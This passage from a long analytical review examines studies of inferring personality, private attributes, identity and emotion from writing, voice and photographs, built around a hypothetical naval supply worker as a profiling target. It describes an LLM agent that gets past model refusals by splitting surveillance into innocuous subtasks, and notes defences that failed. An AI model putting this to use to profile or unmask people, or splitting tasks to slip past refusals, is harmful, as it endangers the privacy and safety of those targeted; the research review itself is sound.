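To estimate how much this could matter, suppose there were only two groups of equal size and the model could only tell them apart. Its correlation would then be half the gap between the groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of everyone's scores, which was 1.30 for conscientiousness. A gap of one point would produce a correlation of 0.38. A correlation of 0.718 would require a gap of nearly 1.9 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which seems too large to be the whole explanation. But even with a gap of 1.5 points, the model's correlation within each group would be only about 0.52.

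There are some hints that the model partly recognised groups. Conscientiousness had the widest spread of scores and the highest correlations, and openness had the narrowest spread and nearly the lowest correlations. Large differences between groups would produce that pattern, but so would other things. Zhu and colleagues also tested how a simpler method, regression on embeddings, improved with more training data. For conscientiousness, the correlation fell from 0.581 after training on 82 people to 0.476 after training on all 414. If the method were learning a subtle connection between wording and personality, more examples should have helped, whereas it would need very few to tell firefighters from students. The team suggests the drop may instead have come from not adjusting the method's settings for different amounts of data.

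*Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* also used fine-tuning and regression on embeddings with these interviews, but none of its correlations reached 0.26, which is another reason for caution. The later study fine-tuned a different model, which may explain part of the improvement. But regression on embeddings also improved greatly, to 0.568 for conscientiousness with the best set of embeddings. If differences in the embeddings, the preparation of the transcripts or the choice of test set can change the result that much, other researchers may not get close to 0.718.

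Researchers could settle the question by calculating the correlation separately for each group, or by training a model on four groups and testing it on the fifth. The published tables give results only for all the groups combined. Peters and Matz ran this kind of check for sex and age and found that their correlations barely changed. Until someone does the same for the interviews, 0.718 describes how well a model can distinguish between people in a mixed sample of firefighters, patients, students and others. An analyst interested in Ilse would want to compare her with other supply staff at the same base, where knowing the group doesn't help.

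### When the text contains the answer

Some models have had an even easier clue, because many writers in the Kaggle collection name their own Myers-Briggs type. The collection consists of posts by about 8,600 members of Personality Café, an online forum about personality.

In *Text speaks louder*, Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025) tested how much mentions of a personality type or its letters help a model. They trained models on the original posts and on a version with every such mention hidden, which removed only 1.6% of the words. Because hiding any words might hurt a model, they made a third version with the same share of words hidden at random. They also used a technique that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's decision.

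The researchers concluded that the models had relied on explicit mentions of personality types, which casts doubt on the high accuracy that earlier studies had reported for the forum. By contrast, in a second collection of 2,479 essays, in which people wrote down whatever came to mind for 20 minutes, the words with the most influence on the models generally matched what psychologists say about the Big Five. Accuracy figures for the forum are often higher than those for the essays, so a reader who compared only the figures could easily conclude that the forum models were better at inferring personality.

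Hiding the type names makes the test fairer, but the forum is still not a good stand-in for ordinary writing, because its members know the theory and are practiced at describing themselves in its terms. Someone who believes she is an introvert may write about needing time alone partly because, according to the theory, introverts do. Ilse's posts about her weekends would contain far fewer such clues.

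### Voices and photographs

Several of the studies above began with recordings, but their models worked only from transcripts. Ringwald and colleagues transcribed the video diaries with software, and *From Tasks to Traits* did the same with its group discussions. Their results therefore don't show that a model can judge personality from how someone sounds or looks.

Other systems analyse sound and images, and *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* lists speech recognition and computer vision among the field's techniques. A program can use the pitch, speed and pauses of a voice, or anything visible in a photograph. The difficulty is working out which of these clues relate to personality.

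Age and sex are the most obvious alternative explanations, since both are often easy to recognise from a face or a voice and both are related to questionnaire scores. Converted to correlations, the published statistics for the Facebook sample that Peters and Matz used imply that a program that recognised only whether someone was a woman would have reached about 0.20 for neuroticism. One that could only tell the older half of the sample from the younger half would have reached about 0.22 for conscientiousness. A program that analyses faces could therefore reach correlations of this size by recognising only age or sex.

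Photographs also show choices. Ilse picked a picture of herself beside an expensive-looking bicycle, and she decided how to do her hair, what to wear and whether to smile. These choices may well reflect her personality, but they are not features of her face. A program that relies on them might do reasonably well with profile pictures but fail on personnel-file photographs, where everyone poses the same way against the same background. Someone who knew which cues the program used could also change the result by choosing another picture.

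Voice recordings have a similar problem. Ilse's voice note is fast and ends with a laugh, but she may have been in a hurry, or she may talk that way only to this friend. Her accent, a cold or her phone's microphone could also affect the score. If researchers recorded most of their extraverts in one place and most of their introverts in another, a program could learn to recognise the room instead of the personality trait.

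Researchers can test for these confounds fairly easily. They can compare people of the same age, sex and ethnic background, use standard portraits or recordings made under the same conditions, and give the program several photographs of each person. If Ilse's extraversion score changes a lot when she swaps the bicycle picture for a passport photograph, the score depends mostly on the picture. The same tests are useful for claims that a face reveals someone's political leaning.

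## Social position and private facts judged against records

Ilse's salary, education and address are on record, unlike her conscientiousness, so a guess about any of them is right or wrong. Studies can therefore report the percentage of correct guesses instead of a correlation with a noisy questionnaire. Privacy researchers use the term attribute inference for working out an unstated fact about a person, such as income or home town, from indirect clues.

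Whether an inferred fact counts as correct can depend on how specific the answer must be. "Australia" may or may not be a correct answer for someone who lives in Melbourne. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse at inferring Twitter users' occupations when the job categories were finer. Researchers also rarely have access to payroll records, so they rely on published biographies, survey answers or their own reading of someone's posts.

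### From a hook turn to Melbourne

The best-known example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). Someone complains online about a nasty intersection on their commute, where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". In a hook turn, a driver who wants to turn right pulls over to the left and waits for the lights to change before crossing. Melbourne is known for hook turns, which keep turning cars off the tram tracks, and GPT-4 inferred the city from the term. The word "commute" also suggests that the writer lives there, since a tourist wouldn't get stuck at the same intersection every day. The comment contains no place name, so software that deletes place names would leave it unchanged.

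*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a longer version that adds two clues. The writer is annoyed at the price of "34d", a bra size, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The series first aired in 1990 and 1991, so someone who was 13 to 18 then would have been 45 to 51 in 2023. Together the clues suggest a woman in Melbourne in her late forties. Any of them could mislead, since the writer might have been buying a present or have watched a repeat.

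Weaker clues can also reveal a writer's location when combined. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a writer mentions traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout, a mall that gets crowded before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer), and paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. Roundabouts and malls are common throughout the Gulf, but the district's name, the price and the tea together point to Qatar.

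The odds calculation used earlier for disloyal employees also shows why a single clue can be enough to infer where someone lives. Suppose one in 200 users of a forum lives in Melbourne, and users there are 2,000 times as likely as others to complain about hook turns on their commute. One such complaint raises the odds that the writer lives in Melbourne from 1 to 199 to about 10 to 1. Few if any phrases separate extraverts from introverts that sharply, so a model judging personality has to combine many weak clues.

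To measure how concentrated the clues are, Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, built a profiler that cites the posts behind each guess and ran it on 208 real Reddit users. For a typical user, the posts it cited for age or sex made up only about 3% of the user's history. A model given only those posts still got 52% of the answers right, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts.

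### The Reddit study and newer tests

Staab and colleagues ran the first large test of whether LLMs can infer personal attributes from text. They chose 520 Reddit profiles at random, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and spent about 112 hours reading them to identify eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then gave nine models the same comments without the forum names, which the human readers had been able to see.

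GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5% of the 1,066 facts in the test and a correct answer among its first three guesses for 95.2%. It got 98% right for sex, 86% for location, 72% for occupation and 68% for education. Income was the hardest, at 62.5%, but that figure rests on only 40 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to about three-quarters. Staab and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 worked 240 times faster than a person and at a hundredth of the cost.

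This study checked GPT-4's answers against the researchers' own conclusions from reading the posts, not against records. The main test included only conclusions the researchers were at least "quite certain" about, which covered about a quarter of the 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 people). The 85.5% is therefore GPT-4's success rate on facts that a careful human reader had already worked out, not the share of facts it could discover about a random Reddit user. If a user lied about being a doctor, and the researchers and GPT-4 both gave "doctor" as the user's occupation, GPT-4's answer counted as correct.

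Two smaller tests in the same study judged GPT-4 against recorded facts, a firmer criterion. In one, it correctly identified the gender of 90.2% of 1,900 Twitter users, while the best specialised program in a 2018 competition had managed 82.2% on a similar set. In the other, GPT-4 was given no writing, only a few facts from US census data about each of 1,000 foreign-born New Yorkers, such as occupation, marital status and area of residence, and had to predict another. It beat a program that always guesses the most common answer, and for income, sex and place of birth it nearly matched programs trained on about 100,000 such records. A model that has inferred someone's job and neighbourhood can therefore make a reasonable guess at their income, even if they never mention money.

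Researchers have mostly tested newer models in other ways. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the posts of each of 269 invented users and asked for the same eight attributes, and it got 88.7% right. For real Reddit users, they tested only age and sex, and checked the answers against the labels users display beside their names. GPT-4o was right 94.8% of the time for the 143 users whose histories every method could process.

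*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing what a model can infer from ordinary conversation. The study used 240 real people's answers to a US health survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person in a chat with a supportive chatbot and was told to treat personal information as private. GPT-5.4 then tried to infer 21 attributes of the person from the transcript.

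GPT-5.4 guessed only where it found some evidence. It guessed marital status in 107 of the 240 conversations and was right in 93.5% of them. It guessed occupation in 108 and was right in 65%, and it guessed education in 67 and was right in 58%. It guessed income relative to the poverty line in only eight conversations and was right in three. Overall, its first guesses got about a third of each profile right. Real people might reveal more, because the model found clues to the client's age and sex far more often in transcripts of real counselling sessions than in the simulated chats.

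The newest models can sometimes identify a writer outright. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Without web access, it named the right account for 69% of the comments. Its accuracy depends on how much of the person's writing it has probably seen in training. For accounts it rated very familiar, it was right 88% of the time even at low effort. For accounts it rated a little familiar, it was right 8% of the time at low effort and 38% at maximum effort. It probably couldn't recognise an occasional poster like Ilse.

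*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that links pseudonymous accounts to real people using only publicly available models. An operator who has made that link can use everything else the person has published under either name.

### An agent that builds the whole profile

Chen and colleagues built IcebergExplorer, an agent that finds material about a person itself, whereas researchers supplied the material in the studies so far. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, in this case searching the web and reading pages. IcebergExplorer starts from a name and an affiliation, such as a university. In each round, it searches, discards pages about other people, adds or corrects facts, and looks for gaps to fill in the next round.

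Chen and colleagues sort what the agent finds into three tiers, which they compare to an iceberg. The tip is information that a keyword search would turn up, such as an email address. Below it are facts that a model infers from a single source, as with the hook turn. The deepest tier consists of conclusions drawn by combining sources. One volunteer had posted from cafés near work in one city, from a second city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both. The agent worked out the volunteer's weekly travel, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, and the volunteer confirmed all of it.

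The main test covered 30 first authors from a computer science conference who agreed to take part. Three doctoral students did the same job by hand for comparison.

| Who built the profile | Average time | Facts per person | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 70 | 92% |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 14 minutes | 101 | 79% |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 minutes | 96 | 93% |
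| Doctoral students | 18 minutes | 15 | 100% |

Chen and colleagues summarise their results as over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, but this combines the best figures from different runs. The $3 figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes on average. GPT-4o took five minutes but refused to profile 30% of the people. Either model is still cheap enough to use on thousands of people, and newer models would probably do better.

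The students found far fewer facts, but all of them were right. A profile of 96 facts at 93% accuracy contains about seven errors, and the operator doesn't know which facts are wrong. Many of the correct facts are also harmless. The largest categories were professional accomplishments, such as publications and awards, and online accounts, which academics usually want people to find.

Academics also have unusually complete public records, and Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, as close to a worst case. They then ran the agent with GPT-4.1 on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. It found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. The same model achieved only 79% with the academics, perhaps because people can confirm things about themselves that an outside checker can't. But the sample of volunteers was small, and people anxious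 to stay hidden are unlikely to volunteer. The agent might find very little about Ilse, or confuse her with someone of the same name.

The two defences that Chen and colleagues tested hardly worked. In one, they instructed the models not to help profile private individuals. Across four models and four stages of the process, the only refusals came from GPT-4o, in 7% of its steps at one stage. In the other, they added text to people's web pages to distract the model or feed it false facts, which succeeded in at most 0.23% of cases.

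Google's research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused all 30 requests when asked outright for a profile. The same model refused only 3% of requests when it ran as a component of IcebergExplorer, probably because IcebergExplorer splits the work into small tasks, such as rating a search result or summarising a page, and none of them looks like surveillance. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* gives the same reason for pessimism about blocking misuse.

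### What a voice gives away

Ilse's voice note might reveal facts about her even if its words didn't. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that accept audio on 22,064 clips, many of them from public lectures. The models had to infer age, gender, education, income, social stratum, accent, weight and health from the sound of the voice alone. For the lecturers, the correct answers came from official biographies and public records, and the team discarded any label that its software had only deduced. When models received only a transcript, they did worse than random guessing, so the words probably didn't reveal the answers.

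The nine open-source models averaged 93% for gender. For income they averaged 26%, with individual models ranging from 1% to 61%.

Some of the low scores reflect refusals, which the test counts as wrong answers, so a model can score low even if it is good at inferring these facts from speech. GPT-4o-Audio scored zero on weight because it refused every question about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about income for 35% of the clips but refused to answer for 46%. Among the clips it answered, it was right 64% of the time, slightly more often than the model with the top score.

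Refusal rates also varied by topic. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 61% of questions about income but fewer than 2% of questions about gender. When the team added a short instruction to respect privacy, the average refusal rate across six models rose from 28% to almost 100% for income but stayed below 1% for gender. The models may not treat gender as private information.

The 61% for income is Qwen3-Omni-Flash's score, but it may not mean the model can hear how much people earn. The same model scored 8% on social stratum, which should be closely related to income, and 21% on age, which should be easier to hear. One explanation is that the model tends to give the same answer to a question regardless of who is speaking, and that this answer is right for many of these speakers on income but for few on social stratum.

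To test for default answers, Wang, Lin and colleagues played the models blank audio and recorded their guesses. Qwen3-Omni-Flash strongly favoured certain answers on blank audio, but its answers shifted considerably when the audio contained a voice, so it was doing more than repeating a default. The shift doesn't show what the model was responding to. It may have guessed income from the speaker's sex, accent or lecturing style.

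MERaLION, a weaker model, scored 52% on income even though, according to the team, it gave much the same answers with a voice as with blank audio. Much of the 61% could therefore come from guessing a common answer, and the voice itself may contribute closer to nine percentage points.

Income was also the harder attribute in the tests on text, although the studies differ too much for an exact comparison.

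| Study | Material | Source of the right answers | Sex or gender | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Reddit comments, GPT-4 | Researchers' reading of the posts | 98% | 62.5% (25 of 40) |
| Wang, Keedy and colleagues | Simulated chats, GPT-5.4 | Survey answers | 100% (61 of 61) | 37.5% (3 of 8) |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | Voice clips, nine open-source models | Mostly biographies and public records | 93% | 26% |

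### Ordinary photographs

IcebergExplorer also uses photographs. It transcribes any readable text in the background, looks for clues to where the picture was taken, and notes who else is in it. Location clues can work much like the hook turn, since a style of street sign or electrical socket may be common in one country and rare elsewhere.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent's success rate for photographs was 83% for the academics and 40% for the doctoral students. With GPT-4.1, it was 60% for the volunteers. These figures measure whether the agent found a genuine picture of the right person, not how well it interpreted the picture, so they are weak evidence of whether a model could judge someone's income from their kitchen.

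Image files can also contain hidden data that the camera recorded. Seven of the 49 images that the agent collected in one set of runs still had such data, which revealed details such as the creator, camera model and location. Reading a stored location requires no inference and is usually more reliable than guessing from the scenery.

Ilse's profile photograph shows why possessions are harder to interpret than places. A model might recognise the make of her racing bicycle and look up its price. But she may have borrowed it, bought it second-hand or saved for it for years, and the small kitchen suggests a lower income than the bicycle does. The photograph isn't enough to determine her income, which the payroll office could confirm.

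### Facts and the mind behind them

A profile can be right about nearly everything on record and still reveal little about what the person thinks. In the simulated chats, GPT-5.4's first guess was right 93.5% of the time for marital status but only 40% of the time for how often people felt they got social or emotional support. A married person can still feel alone, and an operator might know Ilse's rank, salary, address and working hours without knowing whether she resents the navy or is proud of it.

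The results for IcebergExplorer were similar. Averaged over four models, 97% of its statements about people's accomplishments were correct, but only 52% of those about their personality, values and beliefs were. Two of the models scored 98% or more in the second category, but the checkers had no questionnaire to compare the statements with, so they might easily have accepted vague or flattering descriptions as correct.

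Facts may nevertheless be more useful to an operator than a personality score. An operator has no easy way to find out which personality scores are wrong, but can check a job title against a staff page. The operator can also use the job title to tell whether the person has access to anything worth seeking, before deciding how to word a message. Whatever her level of neuroticism, Ilse is of interest because she works in the supply office of a naval base.

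Facts can also make a message more relevant. Chen and colleagues used what the agent had found to write job suggestions, product suggestions and headlines for the 30 volunteers. In blind comparisons, the volunteers preferred these to versions written with no knowledge of them in 87% to 90% of choices. The study measured only what appealed to the volunteers, not whether they would buy, apply or change their minds. It also didn't compare facts with personality scores.

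Errors matter more when a message depends on specific facts. If each fact has a 93% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a message that mentions three of them has about a 20% chance of containing a mistake. A message written for an anxious person may just have no effect if Ilse is calm, but one that names the wrong commander could make her report it. An operator can reduce that risk by using only what she has said herself. Her post about a third weekend at work is enough to start a conversation about overtime without inferring anything about her character.

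## Emotion judged from faces, voices and words

There is no record of Ilse's feelings on Sunday evening, as there is of her salary, so a guess about them can only be checked against her own report or the opinions of onlookers. Most emotion-reading software is trained on onlookers' opinions, and it reproduces those much better than it matches people's own reports. How much even perfect software could learn from a face depends on what facial expressions are, which psychologists have disputed for about a century.

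### Two theories of expression

The American psychologist Paul Ekman is the best-known advocate of basic emotion theory, which holds that a few emotions evolved together with characteristic expressions. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The expected face for anger, for example, has lowered brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. The theory allows for exceptions, since people hide their feelings and cultures modify expressions, but it assumes that each emotion has a typical face that is common and distinctive enough for an observer to identify the emotion.

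Some supporters have made the theory less strict. In *Debate*, an exchange with two critics, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also count voice, gaze, head movements and touch as signals of emotion.

The psychologists Lisa Feldman Barrett and James Russell hold the constructionist view that "anger" is a word for many varied episodes, and that the face a person makes depends on the person, the culture and the setting. Someone might scowl at a jammed printer and smile at a superior who has just insulted them, and be angry both times. Russell places feelings on two scales instead of sorting them into a list. The scales are valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and activation (also called arousal), from calm to excited. According to *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025), these are perhaps the two dimensions on which theorists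 agree most, although one proposal has 27 dimensions.

Engineers have borrowed from both sides. Some programs assign an emotion from a list much like Ekman's, and others score valence and activation. Microsoft's website once described the emotions its face software detected as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions", which is basic emotion theory in its simplest form. If that theory is right, software with a good enough camera could detect anger from a stranger's face alone, but if Barrett and Russell are right, it would also need information about the situation.

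### From "scowling" to "angry"

Suppose a camera at the gate of the naval base films Ilse with her brows drawn down, and a program reports that she is angry. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examines whether the evidence supports this kind of inference. The inference rests on several premises, each open to objection.

The program must first be right that Ilse is scowling. The 2019 review reports that software agreed with expert human coders on facial movements more than 90% of the time when people posed facing the camera in good light. In a 2017 contest with everyday images, accuracy was below 83%. Newer software is probably better, but Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) had to code 604 photographs by hand for *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* because the software systematically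 misread certain movements.

Detecting anger from scowls also requires angry people to scowl fairly reliably. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett says that angry people scowl about 25% of the time on average. At other times they may cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. A program that looks for scowls would therefore miss about three-quarters of angry moments.

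Judging anger from a scowl depends just as much on how often people scowl when they are not angry. They may also scowl because they are concentrating, are confused or have indigestion. The 2019 review gives no average rate for such scowls because most studies did not report how often people made the expected face without feeling the emotion.

The missing number, how often people scowl when they aren't angry, could change the conclusion. Suppose people passing the gate are angry 5% of the time, and scowl 25% of the time when they are. If they also scowl 10% of the time when they aren't angry, a person who scowls has about a 12% chance of being angry. If they scowl only 1% of the time when they aren't angry, the chance is about 57%. If they scowl equally often whether or not they are angry, a scowl is no evidence of anger.

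Inferring a person's emotions from their face requires that patterns found on average also hold for that person. But faces differ in anatomy, and some people lack certain facial muscles. Some people look like they are scowling even when their face is at rest, and observers tend to see them as angry. Most of the evidence also comes from industrialised countries. The review found no studies that measured how people in small, remote societies spontaneously move their faces during emotional events.

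Researchers also need to know who was really angry, and no instrument can confirm this. Sweating, for example, may rise, fall or stay the same during anger. Researchers usually ask the participants or observers instead, or assume that an insult makes people angry. "Accuracy" in this field therefore means agreement between one judgment and another.

### The 2019 review and the replies

The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, and its five authors came from different theoretical traditions. They examined the faces people make during emotional episodes and what others infer from those faces. They called the evidence strong if the expected face appeared at least 70% of the time, moderate from 40% and weak from 20%. They adapted these thresholds from proposals by proponents of basic emotion theory.

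For adults in industrialised countries, the review drew on a pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. People experiencing one of the six emotions made the expected face 22% of the time on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The strength of the expression correlated with measures of the emotion at 0.31 on average. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave the broad, eye-crinkling smile that many psychologists regard as the sign of real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

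Earlier evidence looked much stronger, largely because of how researchers collected it. In the typical experiment, people look at a posed face and choose an emotion from a short list. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) cites a major meta-analysis in which 95% of the studies used this kind of method. Participants in Western countries chose the expected answer about 85% of the time. When people can answer in their own words, they may say that a scowling person is sad, hungry or concentrating. The 2019 review cites an experiment in which people choosing from a list appeared to agree on which made-up expressions matched made-up emotions.

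A program that must choose one of eight emotions has the same limitation. It can't answer "concentrating" if that isn't on the list, even if the answer would be obvious to one of Ilse's colleagues.

Defenders of basic emotion theory mostly accept the measurements of how closely emotions and facial expressions are linked, but dispute how to interpret them. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found that the full expected expression accompanied an emotion about 13% of the time, or 23% counting partial expressions. The intensity of the emotion correlated with the intensity of the expression at 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions they examined do not reliably occur with their predicted faces. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, replied that the association is substantial,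 by their calculation as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of pooled effects in personality and social psychology.

Both sides are partly right. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings influence faces, which is what a theory of expression requires, but judging one person's feelings from their face requires a much stronger link. By the conversion used earlier for personality scores, a correlation of 0.30 means that someone with an above-median expression has only about a 60% chance of also having an above-median feeling. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025), a more recent review, similarly describes the link as better than chance but weak and variable.

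Newer studies give some support to basic emotion theorists' view that expressions are more than local customs. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) distinguished 28 dimensions of facial expression and found that 21 had especially similar meanings across cultures. These 21 include counterparts of all six emotions on the usual list, and others such as concentration and tiredness. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of expression that distinguish emotional experiences. But even if a scowl meant anger in every country, many people could still scowl when they are only concentrating.

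### Acted, perceived and felt emotion

Software can score well on one kind of emotion test and fail another, depending on where the correct answers come from. Tests that use acted recordings are the easiest. In a collection such as RAVDESS, which *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) recommends for controlled, high-quality speech, the correct answer is the emotion a performer was told to express. A high score shows that a program recognises how performers portray anger, which may not be how people sound when they are angry.

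Even actors' facial expressions are less consistent when the actors are given a situation to portray instead of an emotion. Le Mau and colleagues studied photographs from two books in which professional actors responded to detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. Participants rated which of 13 emotions each scenario would evoke, and coders recorded the actors' facial movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and distinctive expressions.

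For natural speech, the emotion labels usually come from observers rather than the speakers. MSP-Podcast, the best-known collection, consists of short clips from podcasts. At least five people rate each clip, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025). A majority vote decides the emotion, and the average of the ratings gives the valence and activation.

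*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested how well models trained on such labels predict what speakers feel. The researchers trained one model on the sound of podcast clips and others on the words, then tested them on MuSE, a collection of 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers had rated their own valence and activation immediately after talking, and observers had rated short segments of the recordings. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the transcripts without training it for the task.

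The table gives the concordance correlation coefficient, which is stricter than ordinary correlation because it also penalises scores that are too high, too low or too bunched together. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Judge | Activation, against observers | Activation, against speakers | Valence, against observers | Valence, against speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
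| Model using sound | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Model using words | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| gpt-oss-20B, zero-shot | – | 0.04 | – | 0.34 |
| Human observers | – | −0.18 | – | 0.35 |

The sound model agreed fairly well with human observers about how excited people seemed, but its agreement with the speakers' own ratings was almost zero, and the observers did no better. On valence, gpt-oss-20B and the observers were about equally close to the speakers' ratings. The main problem therefore seems to be that people don't always sound the way they feel, rather than that software is worse than people at hearing emotion. A model that learns from listeners will make many of the same mistakes they do.

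Some of the gap comes from how the researchers measured feelings. Averaging several observers' ratings cancels out some of their individual quirks, whereas a speaker gives a single rating and may use the scale unusually. The models were also compared with observers on short segments but with speakers on whole monologues. But when El-Tawil and colleagues averaged the models' scores over the segments instead, agreement on activation remained close to zero.

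The results were much better on IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. The sound model's agreement on activation was 0.61 with observers and 0.53 with the speakers. But the speakers rated their feelings only after watching recordings of themselves, which made them partly observers too and probably brought their ratings closer to the observers'.

The researchers also found that models did well on the MuSE monologues that were most personally significant to the speaker, as rated by gpt-oss-20B on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's agreement with speakers about valence was 0.8 at level 5, 0.49 at level 4, and close to zero at levels 1 and 2. That seems plausible, since people are likely to reveal more of what they feel when they talk about something important to them.

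The 0.8 should be treated with some caution because the same model rated the significance and guessed the feelings, and the team reviewed only a tenth of the significance ratings by hand. Important subjects may also produce more extreme feelings, both good and bad, which are easier to tell apart. The team's finding of almost no correlation between significance and valence doesn't rule this out, because very good and very bad feelings would cancel each other out.

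Perceived emotion can be the right thing to measure. A model trained on listeners' labels suits a politician's staff who want to know whether a speech sounded angry to voters. An operator who wants to know whether a target is close to tears needs to measure what that person feels.

### Speech in natural conditions

The main recent contest in recognizing emotion in natural speech was held at Interspeech 2025, a speech research conference, and used the MSP-Podcast dataset. According to *MATER* (2025), which describes one entry, teams had 84,260 training clips from 2,112 speakers. They had to sort 3,200 test clips into eight emotion categories or rate each clip's valence, activation and dominance.

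On podcast clips, El-Tawil and colleagues' sound model agreed with observers at 0.65 for activation (how excited a speaker seems) and 0.60 for valence (how positive a speaker seems). The best text model was much worse on activation (0.32) but nearly as good on valence (0.55). Excitement therefore comes across mostly in how people speak, but their words strongly affect how positive they seem.

The challenge's sorting task is easier than judging ordinary conversation for two reasons. The test left out clips on which the raters could not agree, though everyday speech can be ambiguous. It also had equal numbers of clips for each of the eight emotions, so fear was as common as a neutral tone.

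Suppose a program detects half of all fearful clips and wrongly labels 5% of other clips as fearful. When one clip in eight is fearful, as in the challenge, about 59% of its "fear" labels are correct. If only one clip in 100 is fearful, which may be closer to ordinary conversation, about 9% are correct.

Some teams have tried to use disagreement among raters instead of discarding it. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (2025) kept clips in its training data even when they had no agreed emotion. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) trained a model to predict how raters' votes would split. If three of five raters hear anger and two hear sadness, such a model can learn that the clip is ambiguous. Its output should therefore reflect uncertainty better, but it still predicts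 what listeners will say rather than what the speaker feels.

### Writers who label their own feelings

Researchers can compare models and people more directly on written text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had writers label the emotions in their own texts and asked other people and LLMs to label the same texts. Both often missed the emotions the writers had reported, but the LLMs did better than the human readers in nearly every comparison.

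If the models already judge writers' feelings more accurately than human labellers do, training them to copy the labellers could make them worse at judging those feelings. The writers' own labels would be a better training target, but only the writers can provide them.

A 2026 contest, SemEval Task 2, used such labels on a larger scale. American service-industry workers wrote short essays or lists of feeling words over several years and rated their own valence and arousal each time. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes an entry that came first of 25 teams for arousal and sixth for valence in one part of the contest. Its methods included asking LLMs for ratings and training models that used a person's recent ratings and learned how writers differ.

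A person's earlier ratings are useful because moods often carry over, and because some people write "terrible day" about what others would consider a mild annoyance. Ilse's employer or phone might collect similar data, but an outsider with a single post would have none. Even with several entries from each person, the models in the diary study described earlier tracked day-to-day changes only weakly.

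### Whom the systems misread

An average score can hide large differences between groups. In the meta-analysis that Barrett cites, agreement on posed faces was about 85% in Western countries but 72% in cultures less similar to the United States, even though participants usually had a list to choose from. People with little exposure to Western culture differed more. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that emotion perception is universal. In one of its tests, described in the 2019 review, Hadza participants in Tanzania matched faces to short stories. Of the 27 with the least contact with other cultures, only 12 reliably chose the wide-eyed, gasping face for the story about fear.

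On the Trobriand Islands in Papua New Guinea, people consistently see that same gasping face as a threat. A program using the usual labels would classify the person as frightened, while islanders would see someone about to attack. That mistake would be dangerous for a soldier or police officer relying on the program.

Disability and age create other errors. For people born blind, the 2019 review rated the evidence for the expected expressions as "unsupported to weak", which on its scale means they appeared less than 40% of the time and in some cases less than 20%. Someone with facial paralysis may be unable to scowl. People with alexithymia have difficulty putting their emotions into words, so even a test against self-reports may misrepresent them. Of 19 facial configurations researchers had proposed for negative emotions in infants, only three were the same as those for adults.

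A test that uses observers' labels can hide errors related to race or sex. Suppose the labellers hear 20% of calm men as angry but only 10% of calm women. A model that copies them perfectly gets full marks for both sexes, even though it wrongly calls calm men angry twice as often as calm women. The same would happen if labellers tended to see one ethnic group as angrier than another. To find such errors, researchers need people's own reports of their emotions and separate results for each group. The Interspeech challenge gave entrants test clips without transcripts or other information, which made even a simple comparison between groups difficult.

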